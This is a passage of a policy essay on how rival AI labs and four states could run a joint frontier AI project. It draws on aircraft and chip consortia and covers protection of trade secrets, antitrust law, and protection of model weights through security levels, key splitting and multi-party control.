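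In June, Airbus then formed "Team Gen 6" with seven other companies to build a new fighter, mainly under German leadership. The other members include the missile maker MBDA, the engine maker MTU and the electronics firms Hensoldt and Rohde & Schwarz. None of them builds complete fighters, so their skills complement Airbus's and none competes with it for the lead. Three frontier labs could not easily form a group like this, because they have largely the same skills.

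### Why the Eurofighter's partners stayed together

The Eurofighter's partners also competed and guarded their knowledge. Matthews and Al-Saadi report that the partners regard the 42 responsibilities for designing whole systems as the programme's "crown jewels". Each firm does as much of this work as possible itself and gives the less valuable work to suppliers. A partner must explain how its system connects to the rest of the aircraft, but it can keep many of its design methods private. A Rolls-Royce executive still listed protecting intellectual property among the programme's difficulties.

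Fixed responsibilities made the secrets easier to keep, but they don't explain why the firms stayed in the consortium, since FCAS also had assigned leaders for its parts. The firms also still had to talk to each other. In one year, the Eurofighter's partner companies planned 585 meetings and held 796. If labs A, B and C met that often, their researchers would have hundreds of chances to learn something useful from a careless answer.

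It probably helped that aircraft know-how is hard to carry away. An engineer who learns that a rival uses a certain alloy still needs the right furnaces, skilled workers and months of tests to make a part from it. The next fighter that could use the part may also be decades away. But this explanation is hard to test, because hardware know-how is hard to carry away both in programmes that fail and in those that survive.

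The lack of a national alternative fits the history better. France took part in the early talks on a joint European fighter but left in 1985, and Dassault built the Rafale alone. Germany, Italy and Spain had no company that could easily have done the same. British Aerospace came closer, but the UK would have had to pay for the whole development. Germany's defence minister, Volker Rühe, tried to leave the joint project in 1992 but ended up accepting a cheaper version of the aircraft. In 2026, Dassault again believed it could build a fighter alone, and the joint project it belonged to failed.

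On this evidence, frontier labs are poor candidates for a close consortium. Like Dassault, labs A, B and C each have their own product and the ability to develop the next one. This could change if the agency offered computing power that no lab could buy alone, or if states banned frontier training outside the project. Otherwise, the contract has to work even if a lab is free to leave.

### How AI know-how reaches competitors

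Some of the most valuable AI methods can be written down very briefly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that secrets worth $100 million could consist of a few lines of code. He was arguing for more government help with security, so he had a reason to emphasise the danger, but the history of reasoning models supports him. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and one way to train them is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

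OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, and published its training method. Google and Anthropic also released reasoning models within about five months of o1. Nobody has shown that these companies obtained OpenAI's method, and some were already working on similar ideas. A secret that gives a lab an advantage for only four or five months loses much of its value if a joint project reveals it on the first day.

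Employees also take know-how with them when they change labs. Of the 11 researchers Meta announced for its new superintelligence lab on 30 June 2025, seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. The investment firm SignalFire found that year that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. California, where many of these people work, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

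xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired its staff to obtain secrets about its models and data centres, which OpenAI denied. A federal judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. A lab that loses a secret when an employee leaves therefore cannot rely on the courts to stop a competitor from benefiting.

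This evidence concerns ordinary competition, and it could support the opposite conclusion for methods that are about to become common knowledge, since lab A has less to lose by sharing them. But a joint project would reveal newer methods to the companies best able to use them. Labs B and C have the chips, data and staff to try an idea the same week and put it into a commercial product within months.

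Sharing can also be valuable. Matthews and Al-Saadi cite the economist Keith Hartley's view that the Eurofighter's engine is much better than one company would have made alone, because the partners shared their experience. A contract that protects every secret would lose this benefit.

### Sealing a component

General Electric (GE) in the United States and Snecma in France combined their work on the CFM56, a jet engine used on airliners such as the Boeing 737, without sharing the most sensitive part. They planned the engine in the early 1970s. GE contributed the core, which compresses the air, burns the fuel and drives the compressor. The core came from the engine of the B-1 bomber, so in 1972 the American government refused to let GE export the technology.

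Presidents Richard Nixon and Georges Pompidou settled the matter in 1973. GE would build the core in the United States and ship it to France as a finished unit, and Snecma would add parts such as the fan and the low-pressure turbine. GE also agreed to pay the American government $80 million, or $20,000 for each of 4,000 expected engines, for the public money spent on the core. The companies founded a joint venture in 1974, each owning half, and have since delivered more than 30,000 engines.

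A sealed core worked because Snecma needed to know only the core's shape, airflow, temperatures and loads. Snecma could run the core without learning how to make one. The companies also needed each other, because Snecma wanted to enter the market for large civil engines and GE wanted a European partner to help it compete with Pratt & Whitney, the leading American manufacturer.

In AI, lab A could keep a base model on its own computers and let lab B train it further through an online service. OpenAI began offering a similar service in May 2025, letting customers train a version of one of its reasoning models on their own tasks without receiving the weights. But lab A would see lab B's tasks and the program that graded the answers. To protect both labs, the training would have to run on computers that neither controlled, with hardware that kept the data encrypted in use.

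A sealed model also reveals more through its use than a sealed engine does. For its R1 release, DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most generated by its larger models, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics. Lab B could copy some of the abilities of lab A's model in this way without seeing its weights or code. The agency can limit the number of answers lab B receives, but a strict limit may leave too few for the joint work.

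Sealing therefore suits components that return little information. A grader that returns only a score reveals less than a model that explains its reasoning. Secret tests are even better suited, because lab A needs only a report of what went wrong. Pretraining is a poor fit because it has no clean interface.

### Separating people and delaying licences

The labs could instead lend researchers to a joint team and keep them away from their employers' commercial work. When they return, they would spend some months on other tasks until the partners' secrets had lost most of their value. Google DeepMind already uses a similar method in the UK. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some departing staff there had to wait up to a year before joining a competitor.

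Besides the cost of salaries, separation takes researchers away from their lab's own frontier work. A researcher who spends a year on the project and six months waiting is away for 18 months, a long time when competitors release new models every few months. The labs would be tempted to send people they could spare. Researchers might also resign and join a partner lab, and in California their employer could do little to stop them. Separation is more practical for a few specialists, such as those who test the joint model, than for a whole training team.

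A neutral integrator would collect each lab's contribution and combine them itself, so the labs never saw one another's work. Eurofighter GmbH coordinates the aircraft programme but is not neutral, because the partner firms own it. An AI integrator would need independent owners and could not sell a model of its own. It would also need people who could train a frontier model, and most of them work for the labs. If the agency hired enough of them, it would have created another frontier lab, one that held the secrets of all three competitors. Lab A would then have to worry about where the integrator's staff went next, as well as theft by outsiders.

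An integrator is more useful for work that requires less knowledge of how models are trained. It could run each lab's secret tests on the other labs' models, or host the finished model. A government institute could do this work without becoming a competitor.

A licence with a delay lets lab A use a method alone for an agreed period before labs B and C receive it. Suppose that the method earns lab A $0.4 billion a month while its competitors lack it, and that they would discover it themselves after eight months (invented figures). If the contract delays disclosure by d months, with d no greater than eight, lab A loses

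0.4 × (8 − d) billion dollars.

This loss adds to lab A's earlier minimum price of $18 billion.

| Delay | Loss from disclosure | Lab A's minimum price | Result if the agency offers $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.2 billion | $21.2 billion | Lab A refuses |
| 3 months | $2.0 billion | $20.0 billion | Lab A gains nothing |
| 6 months | $0.8 billion | $18.8 billion | Lab A gains $1.2 billion |

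The six-month delay makes the contract attractive to lab A, but labs B and C receive the method only two months before they would have found it anyway. If an aircraft technique stays secret for ten years, a three-year delay still leaves partners seven years of benefit. Delayed licences therefore give partners little benefit from training methods, which they would soon discover themselves. They make more sense for knowledge that spreads more slowly, such as how to build more reliable data centres.

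### Sharing only what rivals will share

American chipmakers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they were losing their market to Japanese companies. In 1987, fourteen of them founded SEMATECH, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it.

The members of the chip consortium SEMATECH first considered developing manufacturing processes together, but several were unwilling to share their best ones, so SEMATECH turned to the machines and materials that all of them bought from outside suppliers. A better machine for printing circuits helped every member, and none had to explain how it designed or made its chips. More than half of the roughly 400 technical staff were on loan from the members, usually for six months to two and a half years. They were supposed to take what they learned back to their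 companies, which was acceptable because the consortium had chosen subjects that didn't require members to reveal their secrets.

The American chip industry recovered in the early 1990s, but SEMATECH's part in this is disputed, because American firms also moved into more profitable chips and South Korean firms took business from Japan. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership reduced the companies' own research spending by about $300 million a year in total, which they interpreted as a sign that members were avoiding duplicate work. Some members were dissatisfied, and three had left by 1993.

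Frontier labs already share some things voluntarily. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. In December Anthropic gave its Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. In both cases the companies benefited from shared knowledge or a shared standard and kept their training methods private.

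A joint AI programme could begin with safety tests, defences against cyberattacks, secure chips and ways to detect deception in models. Some safety research will be sensitive, because a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it sell better. Competition law limits what the labs may tell one another. But each lab has a reason to want the others to succeed in these fields, since a serious accident at one would harm them all.

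The drawback is that this work would not produce a joint frontier model. It would also need far less than $60 billion, since SEMATECH spent about $200 million a year. If the states want a model as well, they can combine shared safety research with the parallel training runs described earlier. Each lab would keep its training methods, and the agency would share only the tests and safety tools. Of the available arrangements, this one requires the least trust between the labs.

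### Noticing that a protection has failed

The agency would usually notice a failure through the labs' behaviour before anyone could prove a leak.

| Protection | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Sealed component | Partners cannot repair faults without looking inside, or a partner's product begins to imitate the component |
| Separated staff | Labs send inexperienced people, or staff leave the project to join a partner |
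| Neutral integrator | It cannot match the results each lab gets alone, or the labs start to hire its staff |
| Delayed licence | Methods arrive after competitors have already found them |
| Limited joint work | Labs stop attending, or never use the joint results in their own products |

A partner's sudden use of a similar method is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 20% chance that lab A's method has leaked to lab B. Lab B would adopt a leaked method within six months with a probability of 90%, but it would also have a 40% chance of finding the method on its own (invented figures). If lab B does adopt it, the probability of a leak is

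(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.50 = 36%.

Lab B is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. Lab A would need other evidence, such as copied files or a message from a former employee.

The labs can at least make it easier to show who had a method first. At signature, each lab could write down its secret methods, add a long random number to each description and calculate a digital fingerprint of the result. It would give the agency only the fingerprints, from which nobody can recover the text. In a dispute, lab A would show the description and number to an arbitrator, who would check that they produced the same fingerprint. This avoids the problem with F4E's lists, because the labs can register background knowledge without describing it to anyone. A match would prove that lab A already had the method when it signed, but not that lab B had taken it.

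## Making the cooperation lawful under competition law

Labs A, B and C would keep secrets from one another to protect themselves. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell one another and agree on, but its purpose is to protect their customers. The main danger is a cartel, in which competitors agree to charge more, sell less or stay out of one another's markets.

An aircraft consortium seldom raises this problem with its main customers, because they are governments that asked the firms to combine and that audit the costs. When the Typhoon's workshare rules excluded a cheaper bid for the flight-control system, the states that had made those rules paid the difference. Foreign buyers didn't ask for the combination, but they can choose a Rafale or an F-35 instead. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets governments protect essential security interests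 in arms production, provided they don't harm competition in products that are not specifically military.

A general-purpose AI model is not specifically military, and the four states would be four customers among millions. If the labs used project meetings to agree on a subscription price, or to hold back new models until all three were ready, they would harm businesses and consumers. The agency's auditors might never notice, because they would check only the project's spending.

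### How the law judges joint research

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide markets as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements, including most joint research, under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

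Safety may not count as a benefit that justifies restricting competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence of its ban on competitive bidding, which was that price competition would endanger the public. Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, accepts that judges might be more lenient with frontier AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the labs, but he doubts that a lab's lawyers would want to spend years in court testing this.

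In the EU, an agreement that restricts competition is lawful only if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition in the market. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%. The leading labs would probably exceed that, although it depends on how regulators define the market. They could still cooperate, but they would have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the four conditions.

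The regulation also requires openness that lab A would resist. Every partner must have full access to the final results. If the partners plan to use the results separately, each must also have access to any existing know-how of the others that is indispensable for doing so. An agreement that protects lab A's secrets well may therefore not qualify for the exemption.

Under either system, it helps if the partners could not have done the work alone. Most of the Typhoon's partner firms could claim that they were unable to build a fighter alone. Three labs that each train frontier models will find it harder to make that claim about a joint model, unless the training run is too large for any one of them to afford.

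### Four routes to legal protection

American law offers the labs three existing routes, and Congress could create a fourth.

| Route | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it currently intends to sue | The department can change its mind, and states and customers can still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts apply the rule of reason, and labs that notify the government avoid triple damages | Market division, most sales restrictions and needless exchange of price information |
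| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The labs have a defence for actions under an agreement the government has approved | Anything outside the agreement |
| New exemption | Whatever Congress chooses to cover | Anything outside its wording |

None of these routes protects the labs from European competition law.

The Justice Department can issue a business review letter quickly. Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition policy site ProMarket, points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the department issued several to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate. The labs may hesitate to ask for a letter, because the department can decline to state its intentions, and they would then have disclosed their plans to the enforcer without gaining any protection.

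The cooperative research act suits a research contract better. To limit their damages, the labs must notify the government within 90 days of signing, and a notice naming the members and their general aims becomes public. Suppose that subscribers later prove the joint research harmed competition and cost 50 million people $2 a month for a year (invented figures). The damages are

50 million × $2 × 12 = $1.2 billion.

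Ordinary antitrust law triples damages of $1.2 billion to $3.6 billion, and a court can make one defendant pay all of it. Lab A would gain only $2 billion from the contract at the agency's offer of $20 billion, so paying that much would wipe out its gain. A valid notification keeps the damages at $1.2 billion. But for joint production, this limit on damages applies only if the main facilities are in the United States, which could exclude a model that the project runs in four countries.

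Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives stronger protection but requires much more government involvement. The president or a delegate must approve the agreement as a contribution to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this route in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Section 708 would suit a project that the US government wanted to lead, but it would give that government more control over the terms than the other three states might accept.

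### Felstead's proposal

In November 2025, Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, set out a wider plan in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. He argues that most safety cooperation, including joint testing and accident reporting, is probably lawful already. He sees uncertainty as the main obstacle, because a lab that fears an investigation may avoid even lawful cooperation.

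Felstead proposes extending the cooperative research act to cover pauses in development, if they are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers. He also supports an exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, modeled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act sooner by replacing their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines had "safety zones" for partners with a combined market share of up to 20%, or for joint research that had at least three independent rivals. Felstead doubts that either zone would help the leading labs, so he wants a separate one for AI safety research.

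The joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 support his view that the law leaves room for cooperation, since the companies went ahead without an exemption. But they tested only models that were already public. Felstead warns in Lawfare that cooperation involving unreleased models and private research may carry more legal risk.

A joint pause is the hardest case. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme in which labs stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

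- Each lab decides for itself, which raises little concern because there is no agreement.
- The labs sign a contract to pause together, which a court could treat as an illegal limit on output.
- Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, which is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still stops its competitors.
- A law requires the pause, so the labs are obeying the law rather than conspiring.

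The commitments and checks that would make a voluntary pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

### The waiver debate of 2026

This problem became public on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was legally difficult and needed government support, and he asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or new legislation.

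On Felstead's analysis, both could be right. Shared tests probably need no waiver, but an agreed speed limit probably does.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Much of their evidence is that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs asked for government support for a global slowdown. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or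 an exemption.

Public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement to carry it out, and the Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself prove one. Labs A, B and C could not argue that they had no agreement on the joint AI project, because they would have signed a contract. A court would go straight to examining its terms.

An exemption has powerful opponents. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both exemptions and new regulations, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. But other senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), published the same month.

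In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which includes answers from antitrust experts it had asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The experts were less hostile to cooperation than to a formal exemption. Most opposed the exemption, but many wanted guidance, for example through business review letters. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to weighing safety against competition at all. The Chamber, a business group, chose the experts and published their answers without names or a count, so the answers are informed opinion rather than a survey of the profession.

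The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry in February 2026 that may lead to new guidelines for cooperation between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety and security. Guidelines would show the labs what the two agencies are likely to challenge, but they would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

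Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), relies less on agreement between companies. It proposes legislation to control the pace of development and describes steps that Anthropic is taking alone. Felstead's analysis favours both approaches, since neither requires a contract between rivals.

### A standards body asks less of the labs

The three leading labs are already working together on standards. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was developing a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Hassabis's July proposal for an industry-funded organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. The body's planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, according to Stan's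 *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

This shows that rivals will cooperate on safety, but it is weak evidence that they would build a model together. A lab can agree on how to test for dangerous capabilities without explaining how it trains its models or lending its best researchers. It still chooses its own products and prices, and it can leave without abandoning a half-finished model. The body hadn't launched by late September, and nobody had explained how it would enforce its standards.

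Its legal position is less secure than that of its model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms under a federal regulator that approves its rules. The labs had wanted federal oversight too, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order did not get enough support within the administration. The cooperative research act protects standards organisations only if they follow open and balanced procedures, and it does not extend that protection to the companies taking part.

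Companies can also use safety standards against competitors. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal to approve it failed by four votes. The Supreme Court later ruled that the scheme was not immune from antitrust law. The head of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A body that gave smaller developers a vote and published its reasons would be easier to defend.

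### Which tasks belong in the contract

The states can reduce the legal risk by separating the project's tasks before anyone signs.

| Task in the invented project | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one another's released models | Easy to defend | Each lab still makes its own commercial decisions |
| Reporting accidents and security threats | Easy to defend | The labs can leave out prices and product plans |
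| Separate training runs for the agency | Easy to defend | Each lab deals with the agency, not with its rivals |
| Testing unreleased models | Get permission | Testers could learn when a rival plans to release |
| Sharing training methods | Get permission | The labs' commercial models could become more alike |
| Training one joint model | Get permission | Three leading rivals would combine their work |
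| Agreeing on prices or release dates for other customers | Keep out | Customers would lose the benefit of competition |
| Dividing commercial customers or fields | Keep out | Courts usually treat this as illegal per se |
| Promising to slow the labs' own models | Keep out | A court could treat this as a limit on output |

Parallel runs with shared safety research require the least trust and are also the easiest to defend. Even with separate contracts, the agency could pass on information that the labs should not exchange, for example by telling lab A that lab B planned a release in May. The agency should therefore keep each lab's commercial plans confidential. Staff kept apart from commercial work to protect secrets would also have fewer such plans to reveal.

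The labs should not discuss their bids either, since the agency relies on competition between them to keep prices down. If A, B and C secretly agreed on their bids, they would be rigging them, which is a crime in the United States. An open joint offer is different if the agency has asked for one, as the states did with the Typhoon.

A pause clause needs the most careful wording. The agency can reserve the right to stop any training run it pays for, since a customer may stop buying. If one lab's model fails a safety test, the agency can suspend all three project runs while it investigates. But the contract should leave each lab free to decide what to do with its own commercial models. If the states want commercial development to slow down too, they should require it by law, which would also bind labs outside the project.

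## Securing the model and deciding who may have it

The contract must also protect the finished model from theft and settle which customers may use it. Aircraft programmes control who may buy through export consent. In 2018 Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Because German factories make parts of every Typhoon, this held up a British plan to sell 48 more of the jets to Saudi Arabia until Germany dropped its objection in January 2024.

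### Why a fighter spreads slowly

A thief who steals the drawings of a fighter still lacks the factory to build it. A country that buys the aircraft depends on the makers for spare parts, software and weapons for as long as it flies them, so a supplying government can withdraw support years after delivery. The United States stopped supplying parts for Iran's F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution. In 2007 it was shredding its own retired F-14s to keep their parts from reaching Iran.

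Iran still kept some of its F-14s flying for decades by stripping others for parts, smuggling parts in and making its own. States with strong aircraft industries have copied whole aircraft. Soviet engineers took apart one of the American B-29 bombers that had landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and their copy first flew in 1947. China assembled about 100 Russian Su-27 fighters under licence and then built its own version without permission, although it went on buying Russian engines for years. Requiring export consent can therefore hold back most countries for a long time, but it only delays the most capable ones.

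### What a thief gets with the weights

A thief who has a model's weights can run it with only computers and knowledge of its structure, which the weights may reveal, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The owner cannot recall the stolen copy, and unlike an aircraft, it needs no spare parts that the owner could withhold. Many safeguards are part of the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes, so a thief who can retrain the model can remove them.

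Rivals can also learn from a model's answers, or from a brief conversation about its methods, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns. But they must still pay to train their own model, so the weights need the strongest protection.

### Four copies, four targets

Each Typhoon partner has its own assembly line and the technical data to run it. The AI equivalent would be a full copy of the weights and training code in each country. National serving centres would share the work cheaply, but each one would give thieves another place to attack. RAND points out that thieves need only one poorly guarded copy, however well the owner protects the rest.

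Models have already leaked through people the developer trusted with a copy. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later the weights were on the open internet. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but these leaks did not require anyone to break in.

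As an invented example, suppose that each site has a 10% chance of having its copy of the model stolen during the three-year contract, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 10% with one site and 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% with four. If one of the four is badly run and has a 30% chance of theft, the overall chance rises to 49%, and a skilled attacker would look for that site.

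### How well the labs guard their weights

RAND's report introduced a scale of five security levels, which labs and governments now widely use. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-step login, basic access controls |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, a log of all sensitive access |
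| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

According to Belfield, no company met level 3 in 2024. The leading labs have since improved, but not enough to stop a determined state. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a Financial Times report that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar estimate for frontier labs in general.

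Anthropic's published standard had the same limit in 2025. It covered criminals, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but state-backed hackers only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" (as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

MacAskill's draft treaty goes much further, requiring models that nobody can steal "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks", which corresponds to level 5. In 2024, RAND considered that level not yet possible and expected labs to need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed over months with labs and government partners, warns that work must start now to keep level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. A three-year contract signed today could therefore end at about the time the protection it needs becomes available.

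A joint contract could speed up this work. Belfield writes that the higher levels would subject staff to intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel, and work in windowless rooms where phones are banned. A lab that imposed these rules alone would lose researchers to its competitors, but the agency could impose them on labs A, B and C at the same time. The states could also give the labs classified intelligence about the hackers targeting them.

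Labs will accept some delay for security even without a contract. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, partly to protect the weights better. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if progress is too slow.

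### Splitting the key among the states

In MacAskill's Forethought proposal, each founding member holds part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can decrypt them. The draft names nine founders, so six would have to agree and any four could block decryption. The main purpose is to stop the United States, which would host half of the computing, from taking the model for itself.

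MacAskill does not specify a method and adds the condition "if technically feasible". For a stored model, it is. The project can encrypt the weights and divide the key among the states, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the invented project, two-thirds of four states means three. The project chooses a random curve

f(x) = K + ax + bx²,

where K is the key, and gives each state one point on it. Three points determine the curve and therefore K, which is its value at x = 0. Through any two points there is a curve for every possible key, so two states together learn nothing. (In practice the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number.)

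If each state has the same 10% chance of losing its share, the chance that a thief obtains at least three of the four is

(4 × 0.1³ × 0.9) + 0.1⁴ = 0.37%.

| How the project stores the model | Chance of theft in three years (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| One full copy | 10% |
| A full copy in each of the four states | 34% |
| An encrypted copy, with a key that any three states can rebuild | 0.4% |

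Extra partners make theft easier if each holds a copy of the model, but they can make it harder if each holds only a share of the key.

The low figure applies only while the model is in storage. The chips need the weights in readable form to answer a question, so a data centre that serves the model remains a target however many states hold shares. Confidential computing, which decrypts data only inside a protected part of the chip, would reduce this risk. RAND's experts strongly favoured it, but in 2024 it was not ready for this use. *AI Security Priorities* proposes going further, with purpose-built devices that hold the weights and have minimal connection to the outside.

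Splitting the key also works only if no other copy of the model exists. Labs save many versions of a model during training, and lab A would have to delete them all or hand them over. Inspectors can check only the systems they know about, so they cannot prove that nobody kept a copy elsewhere.

### Shutdown switches and joint approval

MacAskill also proposes fitting the project's data centres with shutdown switches that the leaders of every founding member can use. A switch would have to work even if the host government opposed its use, but that government controls the building, the power supply and the guards. It could disconnect the switch or copy the weights before anyone used it. If any one member could shut down a data centre alone, mistaken shutdowns would also be more likely, and hackers would have more switches to attack.

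Belfield describes a mechanism that would be harder for a host to defeat. A processor on each chip would need a digital certificate that an outside party regularly renewed, and without it the chip would slow down or stop. A government that seized the data centre would still need its partners' signatures to renew the certificates. But the chips must contain this feature from the start, and in 2024 engineers were still developing it.

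The same kind of hardware could give each partner a veto over training. Under Belfield's multi-party control, the chips would begin a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. This assumes the parties can judge a run before it starts, although labs often learn what a model can do only afterwards. It also assumes nobody has enough unrestricted chips elsewhere to train without approval. Once a model exists, the veto gives little protection against misuse, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

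Belfield proposes multi-party control as part of an agreement on chip exports. He expects the US government to make the final decisions in his joint AI project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project under the US government alone and proposes that Congress empower a board of technical experts to approve or reject new training runs. A US-only project avoids sharing secrets with allies, but only US institutions would check the government.

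### Partners as a check and as a risk

Belfield expects a purely national project to be the most secure, a private one the least secure, and an allied one the least prone to misuse. A leader who wanted to use advanced AI for a surprise attack would struggle to persuade several allies to join in secretly. The partners would also have to know when each training run began and how much computing it used, which would make a run harder to hide.

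Klaus Fuchs is the standard example of the risk of taking on partners. A German-born physicist with British citizenship, he passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. Belfield replies that several of the other atomic spies were American. Partners can bring spies with them, but a purely American project might also have leaked secrets.

Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States under American security. This limits the number of sites but leaves the allies with no physical control. MacAskill's plan gives the allies that control by placing half of the computing outside the United States, but this leaves more sites to defend.

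A compromise is to give the partners vetoes without giving each one a copy. A state can hold a share of the key or sign off on a training run without hosting any weights. The four states could keep the running model at two well-guarded sites in different countries. On the earlier assumptions, the chance of theft would be 19%, compared with 34% for four sites, and neither host could deprive the others of every working copy. The other two states could supply electricity, data or testing in return for their share of the work.

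### Access through a service

Most customers need only a model's answers, which they can get through an online service without receiving the weights. The provider can see how customers use the model, block dangerous requests and close accounts. It can also make the weights harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the site, because weights are far larger than answers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's weights take up two terabytes, that each active user receives 300 bytes of text a second (about 50 words), and that the provider caps outgoing data at what its users need. A thief who took over the whole connection would need 77 days to copy the weights if the model had 1,000 active users, but less than two hours if it had a million. By this arithmetic, such limits suit a dangerous model with few customers much better than a mass-market product. RAND's experts disagreed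 about whether the limits are effective and whether they would harm legitimate use.

Anthropic tried such a restricted service in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. Both groups were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

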